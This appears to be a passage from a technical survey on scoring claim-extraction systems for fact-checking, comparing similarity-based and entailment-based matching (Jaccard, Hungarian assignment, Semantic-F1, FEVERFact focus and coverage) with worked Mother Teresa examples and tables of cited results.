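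Which of the two extractors looks better depends on how strict the annotators are. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, 630 would be factual according to these labels. A stricter team might accept only half of the 630, perhaps because it wants check-worthy claims. A more lenient team might accept all 630 and half of the other 370. The table shows how each extractor would score if its output stayed the same and the changed labels were spread evenly across the sentences it selected and those it skipped.

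| Reference | Factual sentences | VeriScore precision / recall / F1 (%) | DnD precision / recall / F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (invented) | 315 | 49 / 68 / 57 | 32 / 100 / 48 |
| Actual labels | 630 | 98 / 68 / 80 | 64 / 100 / 78 |
| Lenient (invented) | 815 | 99 / 53 / 69 | 82 / 99 / 90 |

VeriScore leads the other extractor by nine points under the strict labels but trails it by 21 under the lenient ones. A developer comparing the two therefore needs to know whether the annotators selected sentences as the extractor's users would.

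Full Fact had a similar experience when its fact-checkers used the claim detector that Konstantinovskiy and colleagues trained. In four live sessions, the detector found every claim that the fact-checkers highlighted by hand, along with others they had not. The team expected this, because fact-checkers highlight only the claims that interest them. The detector would have had perfect recall but lower precision if scored against those highlights.

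Claimify's high score needs a similar qualification, because the same team designed the extractor and the annotation guidelines. Both use the same rule about introductions, for example, which is partly why Claimify rejected a sentence about the many archaeological discoveries of the 21st century that introduced specific examples. The author who took part in the annotation also had the final say on disagreements outside the practice rounds. The scores also exclude sentences that Claimify discarded as ambiguous, some of which would otherwise have counted as misses. This probably made little difference, since only about 70 sentences were excluded this way, not counting fragments and other invalid sentences.

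With 63 percent of sentences labelled factual, an alpha of 0.72 means that two annotators gave the same label about 87 percent of the time. In the two groups of answers that the author labelled, the author's label was always the final one, so a trained colleague would have scored about 87 percent against the final reference. Claimify's accuracy was higher, at 91.8 percent. It evidently follows its developers' idea of a factual claim very closely, but another team's labels would better test whether it finds what other people consider factual.

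## Matching two claim sets by similarity

To score an extractor against a reference set, someone has to decide which extracted claims correspond to which reference claims. People can do this by hand for a few dozen texts, but a test with thousands of sentences needs an automatic method. A cheap one is to give every pair of claims a similarity score and accept the pairs that score well. It has four steps:

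1. Represent each claim as a set of words or as an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from the claim's meaning.
2. Compute the similarity between every extracted claim and every reference claim.
3. Choose which pairs count as matches.
4. Turn the matches into precision and recall.

The choice in step 3 can decide which extractor scores higher. For the Mother Teresa sentence, either the coarse set or the fine set can score higher, or the two can tie, even though the similarities are the same.

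### Word overlap

The Jaccard overlap used for annotators' lists can also compare the words in two claims. If A and B are the two claims' sets of words, their similarity is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

The table shows the similarities between the fine set and the human reference set, ignoring capitals, punctuation and the possessive "'s".

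| Fine set | Reference 1: Macedonia for eighteen years | Reference 2: Ireland | Reference 3: most of her life in India |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lived in Macedonia | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 2. Stay lasted eighteen years | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 3. Lived in Ireland | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 4. Moved from Ireland to India | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| 5. Lived most of her life in India | 0.31 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

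In the coarse set, the claim that joins Macedonia and Ireland has a similarity of 0.73 to the first reference claim, 0.45 to the second and 0.25 to the third. The other coarse claim is identical to the third reference claim.

The top row of the table shows an error typical of word overlap. "Mother Teresa lived in Macedonia" is more similar to "Mother Teresa lived in Ireland" than to the reference claim about Macedonia, because word overlap gives the name of the country no more weight than the word "in". A wrong number lowers the similarity just as little. If an extractor wrote that she lived in Macedonia for *eight* years, the similarity to the first reference claim would be 0.78, higher than for either of the faithful claims about Macedonia.

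Jaccard similarity does not depend on word order. Makaiová, Fajčík and Jarolím (2025), in *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak*, give the example "The cat sat on a mat", which has a Jaccard similarity of 1.0 to "The mat sat on a cat" but only 0.5 to "My cat sat on a rug". They also found the opposite problem, where claims with the same meaning share few words. Some of their annotators wrote in Czech and others in Slovak, and a measure based on spelling rated agreement between people (28.3 out of 100) below agreement between people and any of the models they tested (30.7 to 34.9).

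### One-to-one assignment

One way to choose the matches is to allow each claim only one partner. The Hungarian algorithm finds the set of pairs with the highest total similarity under this restriction, without having to try every combination. A threshold then removes pairs that are too dissimilar. If there are m extracted claims and n reference claims, and k pairs remain:

- precision = k ÷ m
- recall = k ÷ n
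- F1 = 2k ÷ (m + n)

With a threshold of 0.5, the algorithm matches both claims in the coarse set but leaves the reference claim about Ireland unmatched. Precision is 2/2, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.80. In the fine set, the algorithm matches claims 1, 3 and 5 with the three reference claims, so precision is 3/5, recall is 3/3 and F1 is 0.75.

Both sets are faithful to the source, but they lose points for different reasons. The coarse set loses recall even though it includes the fact that Mother Teresa lived in Ireland. The fine set loses precision for two claims, one about how long she stayed in Macedonia and one about her move to India. The reference set contains the first fact but not the second, yet one-to-one assignment counts both claims as errors.

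The algorithm can also accept a false match when the true one is missing. Suppose the fine set did not include the claim about Ireland. The highest total would then come from pairing "lived in Macedonia" with "lived in Ireland" (0.67) and the length of the stay with the first reference claim (0.60). Both pairs pass the threshold, so leaving out a correct claim would keep recall at 3/3 while raising precision to 3/4 and F1 to 0.86.

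Some versions of the method handle the threshold differently. *PulseBench-Tab* (2026), a benchmark for extracting tables from documents, has no cut-off at this stage and divides the total similarity of the assigned pairs by m for precision and by n for recall. With the word overlaps above, this gives the coarse set an F1 of 0.69 and the fine set 0.66. *FactReview* first selects the acceptable pairs and then finds the largest number of one-to-one matches among them, using total similarity only to break ties.

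The number of matches can depend on whether the similarity threshold is applied before or after claims are paired. Suppose extracted claim A has similarities of 1.0 and 0.6 to the first and second reference claims, and extracted claim B has similarities of 0.6 and 0.3. The pairing with the highest total similarity (1.3) matches A with the first reference claim and B with the second, but B's pair then fails a threshold of 0.5, which leaves one match. Applying the threshold first rules out B's pair with the second reference claim and allows two matches at 0.6. The additional match is an improvement only if the pairs that pass the threshold have the same meaning.

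Under any of these versions, a surplus claim has no partner and lowers the score. Makaiová's team saw how much this can matter when they compared claims that language models extracted from 60 Czech news comments with claims a person wrote. They matched the claims with the Hungarian algorithm and padded the shorter list with entries that score zero. GPT-4o mini came first on all four similarity measures and also came closest to the right number of claims, with an average surplus of 0.43 per comment, compared with 1.23 to 1.65 for the other systems.

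The team then told each model how many claims to write. GPT-4o mini's BERTScore rose from 60.2 to 66.4, while Claude Sonnet 3.7's rose from 52.8 to 83.4. GPT-4o mini now came last on every measure and received the fewest votes when people chose between pairs of outputs. Makaiová and colleagues conclude that some models had scored well mainly because they wrote fewer claims. Knowing the number may also have helped the models choose better claims, so removing the penalty may not explain all of the change in score. But even in the first round, people had shown no clear preference for GPT-4o mini, which received 38 votes to Sonnet's 40.

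### Nearest match

The alternative is to let every claim choose its closest counterpart, even if another claim has already chosen the same one. With s(i, j) for the similarity of extracted claim i and reference claim j, and t for the threshold:

- precision = share of extracted claims for which the highest s(i, j) over all reference claims is at least t
- recall = share of reference claims for which the highest s(i, j) over all extracted claims is at least t

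*PaperTrail* uses this rule with embeddings and a threshold of 0.9. With word overlap and a threshold of 0.5, claims 1, 2, 3 and 5 of the fine set each have a counterpart and claim 4 does not, so precision is 4/5 and recall is 3/3. This is an improvement in that the claim about the length of the stay no longer counts as an error, but claim 1 is matched with the wrong country.

Researchers can also drop the threshold and average the highest similarities directly. The table compares the rules on the same word overlaps.

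| Rule | Coarse set: precision / recall / F1 | Fine set: precision / recall / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, threshold 0.50 | 1.00 / 0.67 / 0.80 | 0.60 / 1.00 / 0.75 |
| Nearest match, threshold 0.50 | 1.00 / 0.67 / 0.80 | 0.80 / 1.00 / 0.89 |
| Nearest match, threshold 0.45 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.80 / 1.00 / 0.89 |
| Nearest match, no threshold | 0.86 / 0.73 / 0.79 | 0.72 / 0.88 / 0.79 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.45 gives the coarse set a perfect score, because its joined claim then matches the reference claim about Ireland as well as the one about Macedonia.

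With nearest match, an extractor can raise its precision by repeating a claim. Suppose it adds three rewordings to the fine set: "Mother Teresa resided in Ireland", "Mother Teresa once lived in Ireland" and "Mother Teresa was living in Ireland". All three pass the threshold of 0.5, so precision rises from 4/5 to 7/8 and F1 from 0.89 to 0.93, although the rewordings add no information. One-to-one assignment would lower precision to 3/8. Removing the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because a repeated claim still raises the average similarity whenever it scores above that average.

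Extractors do produce repeated claims. Ullrich and colleagues measured redundancy as the share of an extractor's claims that its other claims already support. Their estimates ranged from 0.14 for GPT-4 Turbo to 0.59 for a small model that generated each claim separately. Reporting redundancy alongside F1 would show when an extractor gained precision by repeating claims. Another option is to merge duplicates before matching, as *FactReview* does.

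*Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment* gives less precision credit to an extracted claim that matches several reference claims, and less recall credit to a reference claim that several extracted claims match. Rewording a claim about Ireland three times would lower recall, but so would dividing the stay in Macedonia into a place and a duration, because the penalty depends on the number of matches and not on whether the extracted claims repeat the reference claim or divide it.

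### Semantic-F1

Tran and colleagues combine nearest match with embeddings in a measure they call Semantic-F1. The embedding model, BGE-large, turns each claim into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The similarity of two claims is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (|u| |v|)

With p₁ to pₘ for the vectors of the extracted claims and r₁ to rₙ for those of the reference claims:

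- precision = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(pᵢ, rⱼ)
- recall = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(pᵢ, rⱼ)

Semantic-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It has no similarity threshold, so a claim that is only somewhat similar to a reference claim still gets most of a point.

Tran and colleagues rejected one-to-one assignment because valid decompositions differ in length. If an extractor divides two reference clauses into five atomic claims, three score zero however good they are, and F1 cannot exceed 4/7, or about 0.57. To see how much the choice matters, they scored the same outputs with and without one-to-one assignment, using 100 examples from each of two datasets. SocialClaimSplit's references divide text at conjunctions, while each WikiSplitBench reference is two sentences written by a Wikipedia editor.

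| Model | SocialClaimSplit, nearest | SocialClaimSplit, one-to-one | WikiSplitBench, nearest | WikiSplitBench, one-to-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Gemma-3-12b | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.72 |

One-to-one scores cannot exceed nearest-match scores, because a claim's assigned partner is never more similar to it than its nearest match, so only the size of the drop is informative. Gemini's drop on WikiSplitBench is what one would expect if it typically wrote about four claims where the editors wrote two sentences. Two pairs with a similarity of 0.87 would then give an F1 of 2 × 1.74 ÷ 6, or 0.58. This supports the argument that one-to-one assignment mostly measures granularity on such data, but it does not show that nearest match measures quality.

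Nearest-match scoring can give a high score to an extractor that fails to split compound sentences. Tran's team tested a program that divides text only at sentence boundaries, and it scored 0.81 on each of their three datasets. On the third, a set of news sentences, it scored 0.814, slightly above the 0.811 for Gemini 2.5 Flash with the team's prompt. An undivided sentence resembles every claim that people might extract from it, so it gets credit for all of them. Under one-to-one assignment, a single undivided sentence could not score above 0.67 against two reference claims.

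With one model, the prompt from *FActScore* scored 0.969 on SocialClaimSplit and Tran's prompt scored 0.956, but the *FActScore* prompt's output was three times as redundant. Tran and colleagues attribute the higher score to writing too many claims. That may be part of the reason, but the score could equally reflect better coverage, since the *FActScore* prompt averaged 10.9 claims per text, almost the same as the 10.8 in the reference, and Tran's averaged 9.9.

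### Is Semantic-F1 better than word overlap?

Averaged over the four models, Semantic-F1 was higher than an F1 based on Jaccard similarity by 15 points on SocialClaimSplit, 27 on WikiSplitBench and 32 on the news sentences. A measure that gave every pair of claims a similarity of 1 would give higher scores than either, so higher scores don't make Semantic-F1 better, although Tran and colleagues present them as an advantage. When they replaced BGE-large with another embedding model, E5-base, Semantic-F1 rose by an average of 5.3 points, and with a third model, MiniLM, it fell by 3.8. The order of the extractors hardly changed, so these differences come from the scale of each embedding model's similarity scores.

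The better argument for embeddings is that they recognise paraphrases. Semantic-F1 gives 0.91 to the earlier WikiSplitBench pair "She has been a member of the Riksdag since 1998" and "Karin Enström is a member of the Riksdag since 1998". Tran and colleagues list the pair's Jaccard score as 0 and say that the sentences share almost no words, but they share seven of thirteen distinct words, a Jaccard similarity of 0.54. Another step in the calculation must have produced the zero, so the gap between the two measures may partly reflect how the team computed the Jaccard scores. Word overlap still undervalues this match, but by much less than the reported scores suggest.

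Tran's team tested Semantic-F1 and the Jaccard measure directly against human preferences. They collected 82 pairs of decompositions, each pair made by two models from the same text, for which the two measures favoured different models. Annotators chose the decomposition in each pair that was more faithful and more useful for fact-checking. The majority agreed with Semantic-F1 in 45 cases and with the Jaccard measure in 34, and three cases were tied.

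The difference is in the expected direction, but with p = 0.22 it could easily be chance. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small to establish that Semantic-F1 is better. If people side with Semantic-F1 in 57 percent of such disagreements, as they did here, a study would need about 400 pairs to have a good chance of confirming it. Because the team included only disagreements, the result also doesn't show how often either measure matches people's preferences overall.

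### Why contradictory claims can look similar

Embedding models are good at recognising that two texts are about the same thing, which is what a search engine needs, but this means they can also rate contradictory claims as similar. Such claims usually name the same person and event and differ in a single word or number, which only slightly changes a vector that summarises the whole sentence. Makaiová and colleagues give the Czech sentences for "Jan goes to work" and "Jan does not go to work", which differ by one prefix and would probably receive a high similarity score.

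*Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment* reports cosine similarities for 600 pairs of claims about people's lives. The average was 0.885 for pairs that contradicted each other, 0.359 for unrelated pairs, and between 0.843 and 0.960 for pairs that agreed at least in part, depending on the type of agreement. A threshold low enough to accept the average pair from the least similar type of agreement would therefore also accept the average contradictory pair. The researchers made the contradictory pairs by changing one detail, such as a date, in matching claims, so these pairs were bound to be similar, but an extractor that copies a date wrongly makes the same kind of error.

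Claims can also be compatible but differ in meaning. According to Tran and colleagues, "John Smith chaired the committee" and "John Smith approved the resolution" can have a similarity of about 0.94 with BGE-large. Pairs of the form "X said Y" and "According to X, Y", which mean the same, score between 0.93 and 0.95, so no threshold can separate the first pair from them.

It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Tran's team checked pairs within extractors' lists that had scored at least 0.92 and found that nearly all were duplicates or close paraphrases. They put false alarms at 0.1 percent, but the exact figure is doubtful because they give the sample size as 200 pairs, in which a single false alarm would be 0.5 percent. The problem was clearly common at a threshold of 0.80, where the share of claims flagged as duplicates was 10 to 11 points higher. The flagged pairs included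 a claim about when a person was born and another about when that person began to reign.

### Setting the threshold

A similarity threshold that works for one embedding model may not suit another, since their scales differ. *PaperTrail* used SPECTER and chose a threshold of 0.9 so that matched claims would be nearly equivalent and not merely about the same topic. The committee example shows that 0.9 would not guarantee this with BGE-large.

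Schmidt and colleagues measured agreement on German administrative documents by computing embeddings of the facts in two lists with SBERT, pairing the facts with the Hungarian algorithm and discarding pairs below a similarity threshold. They chose the threshold whose results deviated least from matches people had made by hand. They also compared SBERT with three other ways of representing the facts, and SBERT consistently came closest to the human matching.

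This is sounder than picking a round number, and other researchers could do the same for their own texts and embedding model. Ideally they would tune the threshold on some of the hand-matched pairs and test it on the rest, because a threshold will always look good on the pairs used to choose it. Even the best threshold is a compromise, because if a contradiction and a paraphrase have the same similarity, it will match both or neither.

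Some researchers therefore use similarity only to find pairs worth examining. *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment* keeps up to five candidates per claim with a similarity above 0.7, which is low enough to include most partial matches. A language model then classifies each pair. *FactReview* also retrieves candidates by similarity, then separately judges whether the two claims state the same proposition under the same conditions. In an audit of 600 candidate pairs, these judgements had a precision of 96.4 percent and a recall of 94.1 percent. The audit included rejected candidates, but it could not detect true matches that the similarity search had missed.

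## Matching two claim sets by entailment

Entailment, unlike similarity, has a direction. "Mother Teresa lived in Macedonia for eighteen years" entails "Mother Teresa lived in Macedonia", but not the reverse.

Entailment is well suited to claim sets that differ in granularity, because a coarse claim can entail several fine ones, and several fine claims can jointly entail a coarse one. It is also better at detecting small errors. A wrong date that barely lowers a similarity score is enough to stop one claim from entailing another.

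### Testing claims in pairs

The strictest way to use entailment is to accept two claims as a match only if each entails the other. Hosseini, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable and Domain-General Abstractive Proposition Segmentation*, use this rule to evaluate models that divide text into claims. An entailment model gives each direction a score between 0 and 1, and the pair receives the lower of the two:

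score(p, q) = min(E(p, q), E(q, p))

E(p, q) is the model's score for whether p entails q. Precision is the average of each extracted claim's highest score with any reference claim. Recall is the average of each reference claim's highest score with any extracted claim.

If an extracted claim contains more than the closest reference claim, the reference claim does not entail it. If the extracted claim contains less, perhaps because it lacks context, it does not entail the reference claim. Either way, the pair scores near zero, even when the extractor has only divided the text differently. For example, one shopping review praises a product's "great options such as the stand". An extractor kept this as one claim, while the annotator split it into two, that the product has great options and that the stand is one of them, so none of the three claims has an equivalent in the other set.

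The rule does penalise extractors that fail to divide sentences. On 383 passages from news summaries, a program that returned every sentence whole had an F1 of 20 out of 100, compared with 56 for the best trained model. When Hosseini and colleagues compared that program's output with the source text instead of the reference claims, it scored 100, because every sentence entails itself.

A looser rule requires entailment in only one direction. An extracted claim counts as supported if any single reference claim entails it, and a reference claim counts as covered if any single extracted claim entails it. This works when one coarse claim corresponds to several fine ones. The first claim in the coarse set for the Mother Teresa sentence entails both that she lived in Macedonia for eighteen years and that she lived in Ireland, so it covers two reference claims.

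The looser rule fails when a claim is supported only by several reference claims together. Neither the reference claim about Macedonia nor the one about Ireland entails the coarse claim that covers both, but together they do. A test that compares one pair of claims at a time therefore marks this correct claim as unsupported.

### Pooling one set of claims

The solution is to join all the claims in one set into a single text and test whether that text entails each claim in the other set. The joined text is the premise, which is treated as true in the entailment test. The coarse claim about Macedonia and Ireland follows when the premise contains all three reference claims.

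Pooling can also help the fine set. Its claim that Mother Teresa's stay in Macedonia lasted eighteen years nearly entails the first reference claim, but a strict judge might object that staying somewhere is not the same as living there. Pooling removes this objection because the premise then also includes the fine set's claim that she lived in Macedonia. The table uses the strict reading for all three rules.

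| Rule | Coarse set: focus / coverage / F | Fine set: focus / coverage / F |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs, both directions | 0.50 / 0.33 / 0.40 | 0.40 / 0.67 / 0.50 |
| Pairs, one direction | 0.50 / 1.00 / 0.67 | 0.80 / 0.67 / 0.73 |
| Pooled premise | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.80 / 1.00 / 0.89 |

If the judge counts an eighteen-year stay in a place as living there, the fine set's F rises to 0.75 under the first rule and 0.89 under the second, but its pooled score does not change.

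Under the pooled rule, the fine set loses a point only for the claim that Mother Teresa moved from Ireland to India, which the annotators left out. The fact that she lived in both countries does not entail that she went directly from one to the other. No matching rule can recover this point, because the reference set lacks the claim.

Pooling can also distinguish a harmless split from a harmful one. Hosseini and colleagues discuss a sentence saying that many things are both pleasant and risky. Their annotator kept it as one claim, but their model split it into the claims that many things are pleasant and that many things are risky. They give this as an example of output that need not be wrong. The annotator's claim entails both of the model's claims, so focus is 2/2. But the model's claims together do not entail the annotator's, because the pleasant things and the risky things could be different.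 Coverage is therefore 0/1, which correctly shows that the split lost information.

Even pooled scores depend somewhat on granularity, because each claim counts once however much it contains. If the fine set joined its two claims about Macedonia, its focus would fall from 4/5 to 3/4 with the same content. Joining the move to India with the claim that she lived there for most of her life would also reduce focus to 3/4, because one unsupported detail makes the whole claim unsupported. A single long claim that combined all three reference claims would score 1.00 on everything. Focus and coverage do not measure whether claims are atomic, so researchers who want atomic claims have to check for them separately.

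### FEVERFact's formulas

Ullrich and colleagues use pooled premises to calculate focus and coverage. Let G be the reference set, C the extracted set, and E(T, c) an entailment model's score for claim c when text T is the premise. Then:

- focus(G, C) = (1/|C|) Σ E(all of G joined, c), summed over the claims c in C
- coverage(G, C) = (1/|G|) Σ E(all of C joined, g), summed over the claims g in G
- F = 2 × focus × coverage ÷ (focus + coverage)

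Coverage is the focus formula with the two sets exchanged. The harmonic mean, F, plays the same part as F1.

The names come from FFCI, a framework for evaluating summaries that measures focus with questions instead of entailment. One model writes questions based on the extracted claims, and another answers them twice, once from the extracted claims and once from the reference claims. Focus is the share of questions that get the same answer both times. When Ullrich and colleagues tried this, errors accumulated across writing the questions, answering them and combining the answers, and the results were too noisy to use.

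For E, they chose AlignScore, a relatively small model that rates whether a text supports a claim. AlignScore divides the premise into chunks of roughly 350 tokens, estimates the probability that each chunk supports the claim, and keeps the highest (*Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, 2024). Because the score is a probability, a claim can earn part of a point.

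Chunking limits pooling because two claims in different chunks can't jointly support a third. This should rarely matter for FEVERFact, where the extractors averaged five or six claims per passage in the human evaluation. For a biography with forty or more claims, the premise could easily exceed one chunk, and some coarse claims would again appear unsupported.

### How the extractors scored

Ullrich and colleagues tested five extractors on 444 passages. QACG, an older system, generates a claim for every named entity in a text. They prompted GPT-4 Turbo with three examples, and trained the Mistral model and two versions of a small T5 model on FEVERFact. One T5 version generates each claim separately, and the other generates the whole list at once. The last column is based on human grading of the extractors' output for 40 of the passages.

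| Extractor | Automatic focus / coverage / F | Human focus / coverage / F |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, trained | 0.58 / 0.63 / 0.61 | 0.60 / 0.69 / 0.64 |
| T5, separate claims | 0.55 / 0.58 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.62 / 0.56 |
| T5, whole list | 0.58 / 0.51 / 0.55 | 0.47 / 0.50 / 0.49 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.21 / 0.81 / 0.34 | 0.24 / 0.79 / 0.37 |
| QACG | 0.20 / 0.67 / 0.30 | 0.19 / 0.60 / 0.28 |

GPT-4 Turbo covered more of the reference claims than any other extractor, but its F was little more than half of Mistral's. This is probably mainly because the reference claims came only from the middle sentence of each passage, which was not marked. In the passage about Mother Teresa, for example, a claim that she founded the Missionaries of Charity is faithful to the text but lowers focus because it comes from the last sentence.

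To estimate roughly how large this effect could be, suppose the three sentences contain the same number of claims and the annotators wrote down every claim in the middle one. An extractor that returned every claim in the passage without a mistake would have a focus of 0.33, a coverage of 1.00 and an F of 0.50. It would rank below all three trained models on the automatic scores.

The gap between GPT-4 Turbo and the trained models therefore exists partly because the trained models had learned the annotation rule from about 3,500 passages. Ullrich and colleagues deliberately left the middle sentence unmarked to see whether models could learn from examples which information was relevant. The results suggest that they can, which is useful to anyone with enough examples of the claims they want. Comparing how well the models extract claims would require marking the middle sentence for all of them.

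### Checking the scores against people

For the human evaluation, annotators saw the reference claims alongside each extractor's claims, without knowing which extractor had written them. They ticked the claims in each list that the other list supported. Altogether, they assessed 1,110 extracted claims.

The human and automatic evaluations rank the five extractors in the same order by F, but in different orders by focus and by coverage. The T5 model that writes the whole list at once ties with Mistral for the highest automatic focus but comes third in the human grades for focus. QACG is second in automatic coverage and fourth in human coverage.

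The matching order by F is encouraging, but the test is fairly easy because any reasonable measure would separate the three models trained on FEVERFact from the two that were not. With the groups separated, a random order within each would be right one time in twelve. The two T5 models are only 0.01 apart in the automatic scores, so slightly different data could have reversed their order.

The two evaluations also cover different samples, so differences between their scores for a single model are hard to interpret. The whole-list T5 model has a focus of 0.58 in the automatic evaluation and 0.47 in the evaluation of 40 passages. AlignScore may have scored the model's claims too high, or the 40 passages may have been unusually hard for the model. Automatic scores for the same 40 passages would show which explanation is right.

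Ullrich and colleagues also measured the root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes. It was 0.23 for focus and 0.22 for coverage. Errors of this size make the score for a single passage unreliable, since a focus of 0.60 could easily correspond to a human grade of 0.40 or 0.80. Averaging over 444 passages removes most of the random error, but it does not help if the model's scores are consistently biased towards one extractor.

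An automatic score can also have the right proportion of supported claims while being wrong about which ones they are. To test for this, the team compared AlignScore's probability for each claim with the annotators' decision, using the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (probability − decision)², where the decision is 1 for a ticked claim and 0 for an unticked one

AlignScore's error was 0.15 for focus and 0.12 for coverage. A scorer that gave every claim the average human grade as its probability would have an error of about 0.23 for coverage and probably between 0.21 and 0.24 for focus. AlignScore therefore does detect individual matches, and it roughly halves the error for coverage.

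People also disagree about matches, though less for focus (alpha 0.75) than for coverage (0.64). In the sample that several people graded, all of them agreed on 88 percent of focus decisions and 82 percent of coverage decisions. If one annotator's ticks replaced AlignScore's probabilities, the Brier score against another annotator would therefore be at most about 0.12 for focus and 0.18 for coverage. AlignScore's errors are in the same range, although it has the advantage that it can output intermediate values such as 0.7, while a person can only tick a box or leave it empty.

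### Weak and repeated claims

Under entailment matching, any claim that follows from the premise counts as a match, however little information it contains. Suppose the fine set also included "Mother Teresa lived somewhere" and "Mother Teresa lived in at least one country". The reference set entails both, so focus would rise from 4/5 to 6/7 and F from 0.89 to 0.92. Even Metropolitansky and Larson's example "California exists" would improve an extractor's score if the reference set mentioned California's plastic bag ban.

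Coverage falls when an extractor replaces informative claims with weak ones. If the reference claim is that the American flag has fifty stars and the extractor writes that it has numerous stars, the extracted claim is supported but the reference claim is not covered. But when an extractor adds weak claims to a complete list, coverage stays the same and focus rises.

Repeating a supported claim raises focus in the same way. *Core* (2024) describes both problems in a related measure, the share of a chatbot's claims that are factually correct. A chatbot can improve its score by making vague, trivially true claims or by repeating, in different words, the facts it is most likely to get right. *Core* proposes counting only claims that are informative and unique.

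Claim lists can repeat information unintentionally. *DnDScore* (2024), on checking claims with added context, applied *Core*'s filter to lists from several extraction methods. The filter removed more claims from a list after context was added than before, because adding context had copied information from one claim into others, making them overlap.

Ullrich and colleagues calculate redundancy with a pooled premise too:

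redundancy(C) = (1/|C|) Σ E(all of C except c, joined, c), summed over the claims c in C

This measure also identifies weak claims such as "Mother Teresa lived somewhere", since the rest of the list will usually entail them. But not every claim it flags should be deleted. If an extractor writes one claim twice, each copy entails the other and redundancy is 1.00, although only one copy is unnecessary. The measure also counts "Mother Teresa lived in Macedonia" as redundant if another claim gives the length of her stay. Ullrich and colleagues did not check the measure against human grades.

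Redundancy still helps to interpret focus. The T5 model that generates claims separately had almost the same focus as Mistral, but its redundancy was 0.59 to Mistral's 0.19. Some of its focus may therefore have come from repeating the same supported facts.

### Claims that change meaning when joined

Joining claims into one text can supply context that the individual claims lack. In another review that Hosseini and colleagues discuss, a customer describes a bass guitar pick. Their model's claims included "I like the material", whereas the annotator's claim referred to the material of this type of pick. In a pooled premise, the model's claim follows a sentence about the pick, so an entailment model will probably connect the material to the pick. The extractor then gets full coverage for a claim that nobody could interpret on its own.

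Pooling can also create false links between claims. If one claim is about John Smith the senator and the next is about "Smith" the footballer, the joined text may seem to describe one man. If claims in a list contradict each other, an entailment model's scores may depend on which of them it gives more weight, since the model doesn't follow the rule in formal logic that a contradiction entails everything.

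Ullrich and colleagues argue that joining the reference claims is safe because annotators wrote them to stand alone. They suggest either removing extracted claims that fail a test for missing context or accepting some noise. They accepted the noise because human graders had found that about 94 percent of the extracted claims stood alone. Researchers testing a weaker extractor, or one that often leaves pronouns in its claims, would have more reason to remove the claims that fail the test first.

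### Errors by entailment models

Every score so far assumes that the entailment model is right, but models differ widely in accuracy. Metropolitansky and Larson labelled 80 claims by hand according to whether the source entailed them. A standard entailment model disagreed with their labels on 32 claims (40 percent) in one configuration and 12 (15 percent) in another. GPT-4o, with a prompt written for the task, disagreed on five (6 percent). The sample is small, but the differences are large enough that the choice of model could determine an extractor's score.

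*Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment* uses 600 pairs of biographical claims to test whether a model can distinguish equivalence, one-way entailment, contradiction and other relations. The results show that a prompted language model is not always the better choice.

| Model | Equivalent pairs | One-way entailment | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large, an entailment model | 90% | 86% | 95% |
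| GPT-5.1 | 97% | 88% and 93% | 97% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 94% | 88% and 91% | 99% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 75% | 2% and 1% | 88% |

Where one-way entailment has two figures, there is one for each direction. The small entailment model performed nearly as well as GPT-5.1, while Ministral almost never detected that one claim contained the other. GPT-5.1 may have had an advantage because it had rewritten many of the test claims before people checked them.

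The entailment model, DeBERTa, labels pairs of claims neutral both when they are unrelated and when they overlap without either entailing the other. For example, one claim might give the district where a woman went to school and another the year she attended. The model's accuracy figures don't reflect this limitation. The language models can put overlapping pairs in a separate category.

All these tests paired a single claim with another claim or with its source. Pooling may be harder, because the model has to combine information from several claims. *Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises* (2017) treats this as a separate task from ordinary entailment for that reason. High accuracy on pairs therefore does not show that a model can score focus and coverage. *FactEHR* (2024), a dataset of facts from clinical notes, chose GPT-4o as its entailment judge after comparing models on five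 benchmarks, including one made from its own notes. Researchers using pooled premises could compare models in the same way on a few hundred hand-labelled examples, as long as some of the examples required several premises together to support a claim.

### Language models as matchers

Several recent projects use a language model to match claims directly. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims in peer reviews, uses GPT-5-mini to determine whether each extracted claim expresses the same atomic proposition as the most similar reference claim. This handles paraphrases, but like two-way entailment between pairs, it counts a correct claim that combines two reference claims as an error, because neither reference claim is equivalent to it.

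*FactReview* reduces this problem by splitting compound statements before matching them. In the running example, the coarse claim about Macedonia and Ireland would become two claims, and every reference claim would have a match. Splitting helps the fine set less, because the reference claim that she lived in Macedonia for eighteen years isn't a compound statement and would probably stay whole. At most one of the fine set's two claims about Macedonia could then match it.

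*Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment* scores extractors twice with the same classifier. The strict score counts only equivalent claims as matches, while the loose score also counts claims that partly overlap. The table gives the average F1 over sentences in four languages, with GPT-5.1 running every extractor's prompts.

| Extractor | Loose F1 | Strict F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 73.7 | 71.2 |
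| VeriScore | 68.3 | 49.5 |
| Factcheck-GPT | 57.3 | 46.9 |
| FActScore | 54.3 | 32.2 |
| DnDScore | 44.4 | 16.7 |

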